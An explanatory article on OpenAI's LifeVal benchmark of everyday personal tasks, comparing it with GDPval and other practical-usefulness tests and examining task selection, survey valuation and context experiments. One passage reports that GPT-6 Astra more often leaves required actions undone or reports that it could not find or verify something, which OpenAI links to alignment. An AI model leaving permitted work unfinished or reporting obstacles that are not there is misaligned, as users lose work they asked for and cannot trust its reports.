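# OpenAI's LifeVal, GDPval and other tests of how useful AI is in practice

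## What LifeVal is and the kinds of test it stands among

LifeVal is a benchmark for comparing AI models, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced it on 2 November 2026. The tasks are ones people face in their private lives, ranging "from finding childcare to managing finances and government paperwork", according to the announcement page, OpenAI's *LifeVal*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released two months earlier, scored 80.6% on average.

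OpenAI's announcement, in the text carried by Targeted News Service, begins by saying that more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week and that the company wants to help them with "the practical challenges of everyday life". The fullest account of the rest comes from a Korean forum for machine-learning programmers, where Park Junghwan (박정환, 2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, extracted the data behind the page's charts. OpenAI's stated aim, as Park renders it, is to go beyond academic tests of knowledge and measure how far AI can help people with their decisions and everyday responsibilities. Such help requires action as well as advice, such as booking a ticket or filling in a form. OpenAI says it has therefore trained its models to use browsers, computers and connectors, which let a model read or act in a user's other services, like email or a calendar.

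Astra's 80.6% is a mean score that may include partial credit, so Park warns against reading it as the share of errands that Astra completed.

OpenAI also says that it has used LifeVal for the past year to track its own models and decide what to improve. Astra's score of 80.6% therefore comes from a test that OpenAI was already using to guide development, not one that was new to it. Developers routinely use tests this way.

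OpenAI's marketing had already covered this subject. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch page from September, shows the model searching for a pediatrician, hunting for an apartment and analysing kindergartens, and promises that it can do many such tasks faster than the user can. LifeVal quantifies much the same claim. It also extends OpenAI's usual standard, which is based on economic value. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said at the launch that Astra probably marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A parent who spends a weekend comparing kindergartens does work of some value, but nobody pays for it and wage statistics don't include it.

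A 16-page paper came out with the announcement. The Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) describes it at length and enthusiastically in *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), and calls LifeVal the world's first benchmark of personalised consumer tasks for agents. That claim depends heavily on the word "personalised", because *ClawBench* (2026), released in April, already covered ordinary users' everyday web tasks in 15 categories. OpenAI could reply that it was using LifeVal in-house by then, and perhaps it was first in that sense, but on the public record it was not the first test of everyday tasks.

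### What an agent does, and who marks it

In one of the LifeVal tasks that Ifeng reproduces, a parent wants a full-time nanny for a daughter. The model has to go through the applicants' résumés and find three candidates who know first aid and CPR, don't smoke, and will accept between $25 and $30 an hour.

A chatbot could give sensible advice on how to interview a nanny, but the parent would still have a pile of résumés to sort through. The task requires an agent, an AI model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system. Astra works this way. Franzen describes it as moving through browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop applications much as a person does, without needing a special interface to each one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI puts Astra's time at roughly 40 minutes a task, in simulations. The agent should end with a deliverable,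 the finished product that was asked for, which for the nanny task is a shortlist of three names.

A shortlist of nannies has no answer key. Two good shortlists might have no names in common, and a bad one might look fine until someone notices that one of the candidates smokes. Makers of practical tests usually deal with this by writing a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking the work. A rubric for the nanny task might have criteria for the first-aid certificate, the hourly rate and whether the list has three people on it.

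OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a test of 750 life-science research tasks, with rubrics that contain 19,020 criteria in total, or about 25 per task. OpenAI says the rubrics are this detailed because the final answer is often a poor guide to the quality of scientific work. A response may reach the right conclusion but overlook a limitation of the assay that would ruin the experiment, or it may reason well for most of the task and still not reach the right answer.

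Experts can apply the criteria, but they are slow and expensive. In GDPval, OpenAI's earlier test of occupational work, an expert took more than an hour on average to compare the deliverables for one task. According to Ifeng, LifeVal relies on model graders, which are AI models that mark the work of other AI models. Model graders make it affordable to run every task many times, but they may share the blind spots of the models whose work they mark, a concern that doesn't arise with human examiners using an answer key.

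### From exams to errands

Older, exam-style tests avoid most of this trouble because their questions have known correct answers. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI put together, is among the hardest. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper that introduced it, gives an example question that asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a number, so marking it takes no judgment, and a model gets no credit for arguing well for a wrong number.

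Models have improved quickly on these exams. When Phan and colleagues published theirs in early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026 the rival developer Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, though Fable could use tools, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Scores rose even more on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI rounds this to 98% and says that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that there is almost no room to measure further improvement.

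Developers began testing AI on practical tasks before they had run out of hard exams. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, two months after Tier 4 had opened with a best score of about 5%, and OpenAI's first health benchmark is older still. The company was certainly concerned about saturation. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) list the lack of an upper limit on its main measure as one of their test's advantages. But their first complaint about academic-style tests is that they concentrate on how difficult the reasoning is, and a difficult question need not resemble anything a person does at work.

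GDPval is an occupational test, meaning that it is built from work people are paid to do. In one published task, the model acts as a manufacturing engineer and must design a jig that lets a single worker reel heavy cable in and out during the final testing of a mining vehicle. Unlike the hummingbird question, which has one correct answer that nobody is waiting for, this task requires a jig that works and drawings that make sense to whoever builds it. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals base each task on a real piece of their own work, and they estimate that an expert needs seven hours per task on average.

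LifeSciBench offers some evidence that this difference affects what models can do and is not only a matter of presentation. In June 2026 GPT-Rosalind, the stronger of the two OpenAI models in the published results, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of the tasks that came with files or web links. Some of that gap may reflect harder science in the second group, since the two groups contained different tasks. Still, OpenAI's analysis found that models had trouble extracting information from complex figures and long sequence files and using it in an answer, a weakness that an exam of short, self-contained questions would do little to reveal.

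OpenAI's two health benchmarks fit neither description well. HealthBench, from May 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians practising across 60 countries took part. OpenAI presented it as going beyond what Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* calls "exam-style queries". OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a similar benchmark for conversations about mental health, where the company says most earlier tests focused on emergencies. It has 1,215 synthetic conversations, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). Both benchmarks deal with private life, as LifeVal does, but they only require the model to reply well,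 not to carry out tasks.

The third kind of test, everyday personal tasks, combines private subject matter with the requirement to finish a job. The nanny search is one example. Yang (杨亮, 2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, explains OpenAI's aim through the kindergarten task, in which the model has to narrow down the options by location, budget, commute and the family's needs rather than just list them. Another task, according to Ifeng, comes from someone who was diagnosed with brain cancer 26 years ago and is about to see a new doctor. The user wants their health records and past visits in a single PDF, together with a list of questions for the appointment.

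These are the tasks that GDPval leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on personally identifiable information, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge, and they gave the model the full context of each task in the prompt. A task such as hiring a nanny would be hard to fit within those rules. Personal tasks also differ in who can judge the result. An experienced manufacturing engineer can assess a stranger's jig because engineers share standards, but only the family is in a similar position to judge its choice of kindergarten. A test of such choices still needs a standard, and the people who write it will not be the ones affected by the choice.

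The boundary between jobs and errands is not sharp. Accountants fill in tax returns for a living, and millions of other people fill in their own. OpenAI's Astra launch page lists Form 1040, the US income tax return, under "everyday knowledge work", along with circuit boards and spreadsheets, but counts an appointment at the motor vehicle office as a life task. *EverydayBench* (2026), which came out in the same month as LifeVal, covers both personal and workplace requests without trying to separate them. Its 77 tasks call for results such as travel plans and product recommendations.

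| Test | Maker | Date | Number of tasks | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI | May 2025 | 5,000 | Conversations about health |
| GDPval | OpenAI | September 2025 | 1,320 | Professional work in 44 occupations |
| LifeSciBench | OpenAI | June 2026 | 750 | Life-science research work |
| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1,215 | Conversations about mental health |
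| LifeVal | OpenAI | November 2026 | 169 | Everyday personal tasks |
| EverydayBench | Researchers outside OpenAI | November 2026 | 77 | Everyday personal and workplace tasks |

The task counts are less comparable than they look in the table, because tasks differ in size. An item in HealthBench is a conversation, while an item in GDPval is most of a day's work. LifeVal's count is also uncertain. Park gives 169, from the chart captions on OpenAI's page, but Ifeng gives 148 in its description of the paper. Neither explains the difference, though OpenAI may have settled on 148 errands and turned some of them into more than one test item. The table uses 169 because OpenAI averages the score over that many tasks.

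## How the tasks are chosen

According to the LifeVal paper, OpenAI drew up a list of 148 activity categories, such as banking or job interviews, then recruited people to write tasks for them, and tested its models on 169 tasks. Ifeng's account mistakenly gives 148 as the number of tasks.

OpenAI had built GDPval in the same order, listing occupations first and then choosing tasks. GDPval's list comes from public statistics on output and pay, while LifeVal's depends on a survey that OpenAI ran itself.

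### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These range from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%, and together make up about three-quarters of the economy. Construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants fall below that threshold.

For GDPval, OpenAI ranked the occupations in each sector by total pay, which is roughly the number of people in the occupation times their average salary. It kept the top five that people do mostly on a computer. To identify these, it used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks, and had its model GPT-4o label every task as digital or not. Tasks that O\*NET rates as more relevant, important and frequent got more weight. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total.

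Registered nurses, recreation workers and concierges all qualified, which may seem surprising for nurses because much of their work is physical. As a check, Patwardhan and colleagues compared occupations' digital shares with an established economic measure of what occupations involve. As expected, the more digital occupations scored higher on non-routine thinking and lower on manual work. This supports GPT-4o's labels on average, but its labels for a particular occupation, such as nursing, could still be wrong.

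Retail has only four occupations on the list, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals from each occupation then wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience, and had 14 on average, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed to the full set. OpenAI's models screened the submissions and flagged any that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes, but the professionals made the final decision. Human reviewers checked each task five times on average. Most people's working days include many five-minute tasks, so screening for simplicity makes GDPval less like a working day, though it probably also makes it a better test.

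GDPval uses GDP only to choose which sectors to include, though its name suggests that the tasks are spread in proportion to GDP. Every occupation then gets 30 tasks, whatever its size. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total, and concierges earn $1.8 billion. If GDPval had distributed its 1,320 tasks by total pay, the managers would have had about 210 and the concierges at most one.

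| Sector | Share of US GDP | Total pay of the chosen occupations | GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | 150 |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 150 |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 150 |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 150 |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | 150 |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 150 |
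| Retail | 6.3% | $583 billion | 120 |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | $259 billion | 150 |
| Information | 5.4% | under $40 billion | 150 |

Real estate and information account for 23% of the tasks but about 3% of the pay. Real estate comes first in the table because of rent, much of which the national accounts treat homeowners as paying to themselves. This rent has little to do with how much work estate agents do. Giving each occupation the same number of tasks lets Patwardhan and colleagues report results for each one separately, but it also means that GDPval's overall average is not an estimate of how much of the country's paid work a model can do.

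The tasks also don't cover most of what people in these occupations do. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. O\*NET lists 1,470 tasks for the 44 occupations, and the published subset touches 208 of these, or 14%. Patwardhan and colleagues base their claim that GDPval covers the majority of work activities on a much coarser O\*NET list of 41 general activities, of which the subset covers 26. The full set presumably covers more of the 1,470, since it has six times as many tasks as the subset.

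### From time diaries to 169 tasks

OpenAI had no wage statistics to go by for LifeVal, so it started from how people spend their time. It used the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics records what people do over a full day, and the Multinational Time Use Study, a database of similar diaries from 25 countries. It merged activities that were nearly the same and removed paid work, which GDPval already covers. The paper gives the year of the American data as 2024 in one passage and 2021 in another. OpenAI concedes that such surveys may miss newer tasks.

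OpenAI considered giving each activity a share of the test in proportion to the hours people spend on it, but decided against it because people spend a great deal of time asleep, and an AI model "cannot sleep for you or eat for you". Choosing health insurance takes far less time but can matter much more.

OpenAI surveyed people on their willingness to pay, the most money a person says they would give for something. Respondents imagined a digital assistant that knows their preferences, never makes a mistake, and can give advice and do digital chores but not physical work. Each respondent saw up to 30 randomly chosen activities and wrote down the most they would have paid for the assistant's help with each one over the whole of 2025, not counting the price of anything it bought for them.

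OpenAI recruited people to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income, and 3,837 of them completed the survey. It then discarded the answers of 2,011, more than half, because they had failed at least one of five questions that checked whether they were paying attention and understood what the assistant could do. That left 1,826 people for the estimates. Discarding confused answers was reasonable and probably better than keeping them. But people who pass all five checks may differ from people who don't, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the 1,826 still resemble the population. The "demographically representative sample" of over 3,800 in the paper's abstract includes the people whose answers were discarded.

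OpenAI averaged the answers for each activity, after lowering the top 5% to the 95th percentile so that a few enormous sums would not dominate. It then divided a target of 800 tasks among the activities in proportion to their value, rounding fractions down. An activity with 1% of the total value would get eight tasks, and one with less than an eighth of a percent would get none. That left the 148 categories, with a combined target of 702 tasks.

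OpenAI evaluated its models on 169 of the 702 tasks, and it doesn't explain what happened to the rest or how the 169 divide among the categories. Every task counts equally, so the survey's values can affect the score only through the number of tasks in each category. If OpenAI kept the proportions, household activities would have about 49 of the 169 tasks and government services four or five. If it used whichever tasks were ready, the survey affected the 80.6% score much less than the paper suggests.

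The number of respondents is less clear than the number of tasks. According to Park, the announcement gives 3,995, a figure that doesn't appear in the paper. Perhaps 3,995 people started the survey and 3,837 finished it, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

To write LifeVal's tasks, OpenAI looked for people who had done a task several times in their own lives and had lived with the results for over a year, a sensible equivalent of GDPval's 14 years on the job. It found most of them in existing pools of task writers, and used blogs and social media to find people with experience of rarer problems such as mould removal. At least three people then reviewed each task, partly to check that it was difficult enough. This means that LifeVal, like GDPval, leans towards hard cases, and a model could do better on an ordinary week's errands than on the test.

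### The price of a job and the price of an errand

GDPval prices each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. In the public subset, the median price is $175, but some very long tasks pull the average up to $398. Prices range from about $13 to $4,114. The professionals reported the hours themselves, and reviewers checked them. Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what such experienced people would cost.

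The main advantage of this method is that it uses wages employers actually pay. But it measures what the work costs, which may be far from what it is worth. For example, an hour of an accountant's time costs the same whether the accountant finds a serious error or finds nothing.

Willingness to pay is supposed to measure worth directly. OpenAI's estimates of it for the 148 categories add up to $1,746 billion a year for the United States, which is where the $1.7 trillion reported in the press comes from.

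| Category | Stated value per person per year | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | $1,812 | $505 billion |
| Caring for and helping others | $1,289 | $329 billion |
| Personal care, including banking and buying a home | $856 | $239 billion |
| Education | $654 | $190 billion |
| Volunteer activities | $386 | $100 billion |
| Consumer purchases | $267 | $81 billion |
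| Government services and civic obligations | $159 | $46 billion |
| All other categories | $938 | $256 billion |

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so $1.7 trillion comes to about $6,300 each, or more than $500 a month. The per-person figures in the paper add up to nearly the same amount, $6,360. This is very hard to believe as a forecast of what Americans would actually spend, because the total is more than half of what all 44 GDPval occupations earn, and students, pensioners and people between jobs would have to pay it along with everyone else. The amount doesn't sound absurd for an assistant that never makes a mistake, since $6,360 would buy every adult about three hours of professional help a week at around $42 an hour, the rate implied by GDPval's public tasks.

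Respondents priced their activities one at a time, and OpenAI added up the averages to get $6,360. One problem is that nobody agreed to pay that total. Someone might pay $200 for help with taxes, or $200 for help with a new kitchen, but not have $400 for both. OpenAI set no overall budget that would have revealed this.

The total also depends on how finely the categories divide people's activities. The American survey has a single entry for eating and drinking, and respondents valued help with it at $13. Volunteering has many entries, including separate ones for computer use, teaching and telephone calls, and each adds a small sum. That is probably why volunteering, surprisingly, comes out ahead of all consumer purchases. Some entries also overlap, such as calling companies that provide household services and using home maintenance services.

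Also, no money changed hands. People tend to name higher sums in a survey than they pay when the offer is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies that used the same method to measure stated and actual values. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, with a long tail of much larger ratios. A 2001 review by John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average.

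Dividing by 1.35 would reduce OpenAI's total to about $1.3 trillion, and dividing by three would reduce it to about $580 billion. Both corrections are uncertain, because economists can compare stated with actual payments only for something they can sell, and nobody can sell a perfect assistant. OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates depend on self-reports, the framing of the survey and what respondents imagine such an assistant could do. The $1.7 trillion is also an estimate for a perfect assistant, not for GPT-6 Astra, which makes mistakes.

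Hypothetical bias may do little harm to the test itself. If people overstated everything by the same factor, each activity's share of the total would stay the same, and so would its share of the tasks. Uneven error would distort the choice of tasks, and the volunteering figure suggests that there is some. In one of the examples that Ifeng reproduces, the model has to manage a team of volunteers before a flood. This is a good task, but it may not come up more often, or matter more, than the weekly shopping.

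OpenAI checked its ranking of activities against household spending, the wages of matching occupations and how people say they feel during each activity. The fit was moderate, with these measures accounting for about 40% of the variation (an R² of about 0.4). OpenAI takes this as evidence that willingness to pay captures something the other measures miss. That may well be true, but a noisy survey would also produce a moderate fit.

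### Whose everyday life

The published examples are American. Park lists an application in Texas for SNAP, the federal food aid programme, and a house hunt in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. Others involve tickets for a show in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and answers to the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Park concludes that OpenAI has given no reason to expect the same scores in Korean or with Korean public services.

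This seems right, and OpenAI also lists as limitations that the survey was in English and centred on the United States. The multinational diaries do little to offset this, because most of the 25 countries are European, neither India nor China is among them, and the diaries only contributed to the list of activities. Americans alone decided what each activity was worth, and so how many tasks it should get.

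Even within the United States, a single example is weak evidence of how well a model handles SNAP, because the rules differ from state to state. A model that fills in the Texas form correctly might still get the Ohio one wrong. Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, which tests models only on SNAP questions, uses 459 scenarios.

Measuring value in money introduces a less visible slant, because what people are willing to pay depends on what they have. A family that qualifies for food aid can't pay much for help with the application, however badly it needs the food, while a family renovating a large house can pay a lot for help with the builders. Government services account for less than 3% of the $1.7 trillion, although OpenAI gives government paperwork as one of three examples in its one-sentence description of LifeVal. The paper also cites research showing that paperwork keeps eligible households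 from claiming benefits. To find the tasks where an assistant would do the most good, OpenAI would need to correct for income, and it describes no such correction.

The task writers are also a selected group, because they had to agree to share their ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations and used them to personalise the tasks. People who don't use ChatGPT, or didn't want to share their conversations, could not take part.

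### Should a test follow GDP?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a rival to GDPval and criticized its method on the day OpenAI announced LifeVal. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a limited number of sectors that can use the most capable models very profitably. They say anyone who wants to track those models should therefore test them in those sectors, and they call it "a mistake" to build a general test from shares of GDP or from the O\*NET list of occupations. Their test covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research that improves AI itself, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

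They have a point about real estate, which GDPval includes as the largest sector of the economy. It contributes 150 tasks, but its five occupations earn only about 2% of the $3 trillion. Here GDP is a poor guide to where the work is, let alone to where AI will be profitable. GDPx is also much harder than GDPval. The best model scores 12%, which leaves plenty of room to tell future models apart, but the score is low partly because Kan and colleagues selected tasks that current models rarely solve.

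The weak part of the argument is the forecast of where AI will pay off. Kan and colleagues use it to choose their domains, so GDPx can't show that the forecast was wrong. If the profits came from insurance, for example, GDPx would miss them. A rule such as "every sector above 5% of GDP" is crude, but it doesn't depend on the tester's opinion of AI, and it makes the tester include sectors that AI companies find dull.

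There is also some evidence that AI is already spreading widely. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Kan and colleagues could reply that some uses, such as a clerk having a chatbot tidy up an email, bring in very little revenue. That is a fair point about revenue, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how AI will affect clerks.

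Much of this disagreement is about purpose. GDPx is meant to track the most capable models and the money they might earn. OpenAI presented GDPval as a way to ground discussion of AI's effect on society in evidence, and pointed out that major technologies such as the internet and the smartphone took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use. To give early warning of AI's effects, a test has to include occupations where few people use AI yet. That makes a strong case for sampling broadly, which would be stronger if OpenAI had weighted the occupations by how many people work in them or by what those people earn.

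LifeVal resembles GDPx more than its subject matter would suggest, because OpenAI aimed to collect more tasks for which people said they would pay more. Taken further, this approach would favour tax planning and home purchases over food aid. A company deciding which features to sell might reasonably choose tasks this way, but it is a worse way to measure how well AI helps people in general with their everyday lives, because people with little money also have errands and often have more forms to fill in.

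## What the model is given and what it must do

The parent's request for a nanny is only a few lines long and, as Ifeng renders it, leaves out the daughter's age, the working hours, and whether the nanny must be able to drive. A friend helping with the search would know some of this already and ask about the rest. An AI model needs the same information, and tests of practical usefulness differ greatly in how much of it they include in the request and how much the model has to look for.

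### From request to shortlist

In a LifeVal task, OpenAI gives the model a request, personal context about the user, and a simulated computer environment to work in. The environment already contains some material, such as an email in the inbox with medical results. The task writer also supplies a rubric for the graders.

The personal context includes all the writer's conversations with ChatGPT, except those the writer archived or deleted, and ChatGPT's memories, which are short notes it keeps about a user between conversations. Some tasks also come with reference files, such as last semester's course schedule. Anything else the model needs but could not find in these places or on the web goes into what OpenAI calls "additional task context". In the nanny task, the parents' working hours might be in an old conversation, while the résumés would probably be files or emails. If the daughter is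 afraid of dogs and nobody told ChatGPT, the writer would have to add that to the additional task context.

OpenAI supplies all this partly to make personal questions gradable. Its example is "What should I have for dinner?", which it says "becomes objectively answerable" once the model knows the user's preferences and what they have eaten recently. That is too strong, because knowing that someone is allergic to peanuts and had pasta last night rules out many dinners but leaves plenty of good ones. Still, a question can be a useful test as long as some answers are clearly wrong.

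The model has to find the relevant facts itself. The conversations are in one folder and the reference files in another. The LifeVal paper gives an example from a task that seems to concern a graduate student's course registration. The model searched the text in both folders for any of eight terms, including "graduate assistant", "student loan" and "dissertation credits", and kept the first 300 lines of results. This is a quick way to search a long history, but it finds only text containing the search terms. For example, a search for "nanny" and "babysitter" would miss a conversation about a toddler who keeps running into the road, which a parent would want a nanny to know about.

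Once it has the facts, the model has to act on them. According to Yang, the kindergarten task requires more than the nanny task because the parent, who has just moved house, wants the child enrolled as well as a recommendation. The model would have to work out from the context what the family needs, narrow down the schools and then complete the enrolment. OpenAI reports a score of 93.1% on this task, well above Astra's average for the whole test.

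Other tasks depend on what is in the user's accounts. In one that Ifeng reproduces, the user wants to fly from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March with at most one stop, using the credit card points in their account. The cheapest flight may therefore be the wrong answer, and the model can't tell without checking the points. In ordinary use, a connector might give it access to this information. OpenAI says better training on connectors, browsers and computer use has raised scores since GPT-5.2, the oldest model it compared. OpenAI allows the model up to eight hours for each attempt.

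### Real conversations, simulated bookings

The conversations in LifeVal are real, but OpenAI removed identifying details from them. In the tasks, the writers replaced personal details with invented ones.

Few tests of this kind use real conversations. Among the related benchmarks that OpenAI discusses, PrefEval tests whether models remember preferences over long synthetic conversations, and Persona2Web uses synthetic profiles and browsing histories. PersonalWAB uses real shopping histories but attaches them to generated profiles. LifeVal's real conversations are an advantage because a researcher who invents a user's history knows which facts the task will need and will find it hard not to state them clearly. Real people change their minds, ask questions on behalf of a friend, and leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

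De-identifying the data can introduce inconsistencies, though this is probably a small problem. If a writer replaces a home address with an invented one, an old remark about the ten-minute walk to the station may no longer fit. The writers could also archive or delete conversations, so the model may not be given the most private ones, which might be the ones that matter for a task about health or money.

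The actions, unlike the conversations, take place in a simulation. OpenAI sends most web interactions to what it calls reinforcement learning environments, simulated software that developers also use to train models by rewarding success. When the model books something there, it changes a record in the simulated service, and OpenAI can compare the records from before and after. The paper lists "managing digital transactions" among the actions that tasks require but doesn't discuss payments separately. Payments and applications made in such an environment would also be simulated, so no real airline or kindergarten would receive them.

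Simulation keeps the test safe and makes it easier to repeat. On the live web, a flight might sell out between one model's attempt and the next, so the two models would face different tasks. LifeVal only partly solves this problem. OpenAI describes the browser tool as searching "an offline version of the web", but lists as a limitation that the stored pages can change between runs, which can change scores on tasks that rely on browsing.

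A larger limitation is that OpenAI describes no other people for the model to deal with, such as a nanny who takes three days to reply or a school secretary who wants another document. It also describes no user the model can consult. Reviewers check that each task is "possible to complete with the provided information". This is a sensible rule for a fair test, but it means the model should never need to ask the parent anything, and knowing when to ask is a large part of being a good assistant. A model that always guesses could do well on LifeVal if its guesses were good, and still be worrying to put in charge of childcare.

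The lack of real consequences also makes one of OpenAI's findings hard to interpret. OpenAI says that some kinds of failure have become more common with Astra, such as leaving a required action undone or reporting that it could not find or verify something. It connects them with Astra being its "most aligned model yet". That may be right in some cases. A model that doesn't submit a form in someone else's name loses marks in a simulation, where submitting does no harm, but with a real form that caution might be wise. But a model also leaves a job unfinished when it isn't good enough to finish it, and OpenAI's categories don't separate failures of ability from failures caused by caution.

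### A work task and an exam question

A GDPval task is one request for one deliverable, and it leaves the model much less to find. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that each public task consists of a prompt and, where the work needs them, reference files. A model asked to design a jig for reeling cable goes through the prompt and any files that come with it, then produces a design. It has no earlier conversations or inbox to search and no website to use.

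The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks gave the model a full written brief, like the one a contractor would need if they had never visited the workplace. Employees rarely get such complete instructions, but they already know which customer is difficult and what the manager disliked about last year's version, and they can ask a colleague if they need to know more.

Exam-style tests need even less context. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google test with 544 prompts that people find easy. In one prompt, it shows the model a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Everything the model needs is in the picture, and it only has to reply.

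A question with little context can still be hard, since models from several developers get the mug count wrong. But the cause of a miscount is fairly clear, while a model that recommends the wrong kindergarten may have missed a remark in an old conversation, misread a school's website or weighed the commute badly, and the final answer alone may not show which.

### What happens when context is missing

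OpenAI has tested how much models depend on the context they get, first with GDPval and then with LifeVal.

OpenAI rewrote the GDPval prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the deliverable. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse on them because it struggled to work out the missing context.

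This result matters when applying GDPval scores to office work, where many requests resemble the short prompts more than the long ones. It doesn't show that models are worse than people at handling vague instructions, because a professional who has to guess the format will sometimes guess wrong too. But professionals can usually ask for clarification, which GDPval doesn't allow.

With LifeVal, OpenAI removed information about the user rather than instructions. It ran the tasks in their normal form and in three altered versions. The first left out the past conversations and memories, the second left out the additional task context, and the third moved the facts from that context into the past conversations, where the model could still find them. OpenAI used the same unnamed model throughout and repeated the comparison at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks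 before it answers.

Removing the additional task context lowered scores at every level. Ifeng compares the drop to falling off a cliff, while OpenAI says only that performance fell "substantially" and gives no figure. A large drop is to be expected, because the additional context consists by definition of essential details found nowhere else, and some tasks cannot be completed properly without them. The experiment confirms that the details are necessary but shows little about how well the model uses them.

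The other two results are more surprising. Removing the conversations and memories had a much smaller effect, even though they are what makes LifeVal distinctive. Moving the additional facts into old conversations lowered scores about as much as deleting them, although the model could still have found them there.

OpenAI reports how often the model met individual rubric criteria that depended on exactly one personal source. It identified these criteria using the task writers' records of where the information for each one could be found.

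| Where the information was | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Additional task context, given directly | 55.8% |
| The same context, moved into past conversations | 41.5% |
| Memories | 47.8% |
| Past conversations | 33.3% |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison because they concern the same kind of information in two different places. Moving that information into the conversations lowered the model's success rate by about 14 percentage points, or a quarter. The last two rows are weaker evidence because criteria that depend on memories or genuine past conversations may be harder in other ways.

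Even 41.5% probably overstates how often the model found the facts that OpenAI had moved, because a model can meet some personal criteria through luck or common sense. For instance, it might leave smokers off a list of nannies without having read that the parent objects to smoking. OpenAI also examined the criteria that supposedly depended on past conversations alone and that the model had met every time. In every case, the information was also available elsewhere in the task, or the model could have inferred it from the titles of the conversations. OpenAI did see the model searching the conversations, sometimes without success, but these perfect scores were not evidence that it had retrieved anything from them.

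Much of the personal information that counts towards the LifeVal score comes from a note that the task writer prepared for the test. This undercuts the way OpenAI presents LifeVal, since the paper begins by describing AI models as "digital superassistants" that are deeply integrated into people's digital lives. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it anyway. In this respect LifeVal is more like GDPval than it first appears, because in both tests someone has already decided what the model needs to know and written it down.

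Most people don't write such a note before asking for help with dinner. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT every day for two years, then types one line about finding a nanny, may well expect it to remember the rest. On this evidence, the help would be noticeably worse than you'd expect from LifeVal's average score. The model in the experiment may not have been Astra, and later models may be better at searching old conversations. But OpenAI also reports that models often miss key information in personal conversations, and that incorrect information or recommendations have been the most stable kind of failure across all the models it tested, including Astra.

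### Other versions of everyday life

Three other tests deal with parts of daily life that LifeVal simplifies or leaves out.

ClawBench, the test of everyday web tasks from April 2026, gives agents 153 tasks on 144 real websites, including purchases, appointments and job applications. The agent uses the site as a customer would, finding the product or form and filling in the details. When it tries to submit them, software intercepts and blocks the request. The site never receives it, and the testers can examine what the agent tried to send.

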